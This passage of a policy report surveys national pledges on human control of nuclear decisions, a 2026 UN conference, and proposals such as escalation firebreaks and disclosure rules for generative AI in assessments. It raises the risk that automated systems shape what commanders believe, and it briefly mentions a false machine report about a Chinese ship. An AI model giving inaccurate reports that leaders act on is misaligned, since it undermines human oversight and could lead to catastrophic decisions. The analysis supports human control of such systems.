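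| Russia | Human involvement and judgment "play a decisive role" (2026, unofficial translation) | Unclear |
| India | Nuclear decisions "will remain under human control" (2026) | Not explicitly |
| Pakistan | Support for "meaningful human control" over decisions on nuclear use | Not explicitly |

On December 4, 2026, the 75 countries that have joined the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear states to ensure human control of all weapons, and warned about AI in both early warning and command. All nine nuclear states boycotted the conference, according to an Associated Press story, *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (Daily Sitka Sentinel, 2026).

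These promises usefully rule out a machine that launches nuclear weapons by itself, but they don't share a definition of control. SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2025) finds that states' positions remain unclear and that states have no common understanding of terms such as "human-in-the-loop". Russia has opposed including "meaningful human control", "reliability" and "explainability" in international agreements, arguing that international law does not clearly define them.

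None of the promises to have a human make the decision covers how far that human should believe the machine. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* describes a fully automated chain that runs from the sensors to a high-confidence recommendation to a leader. A human still makes the decision, so the state has kept its promise, but the leader knows only what the machine has reported. *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration* (2026) argues that the greatest danger may come from AI that shapes what commanders believe, rather than from AI with authority over weapons.

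Several proposals go further. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) recommends moving away from plans for prompt retaliation and holding technical talks on automatic "firebreaks" that would block AI-enabled steps toward nuclear escalation. The association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for security agreements that turn the principle of human control into operational safeguards. Shanahan's 2025 article proposes requiring officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. Such a rule might have exposed the false report about the Chinese ship before the planes took off.

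A rule to help leaders judge whether to believe a warning could specify what evidence, from outside the machine's own data, a person must check before an assessment reaches the president. Other countries could not easily verify compliance, because inspectors can't tell what a computer is doing without seeing its code. But a state would still have good reason to adopt the rule, since its own leader would have to decide whether to believe the warning.
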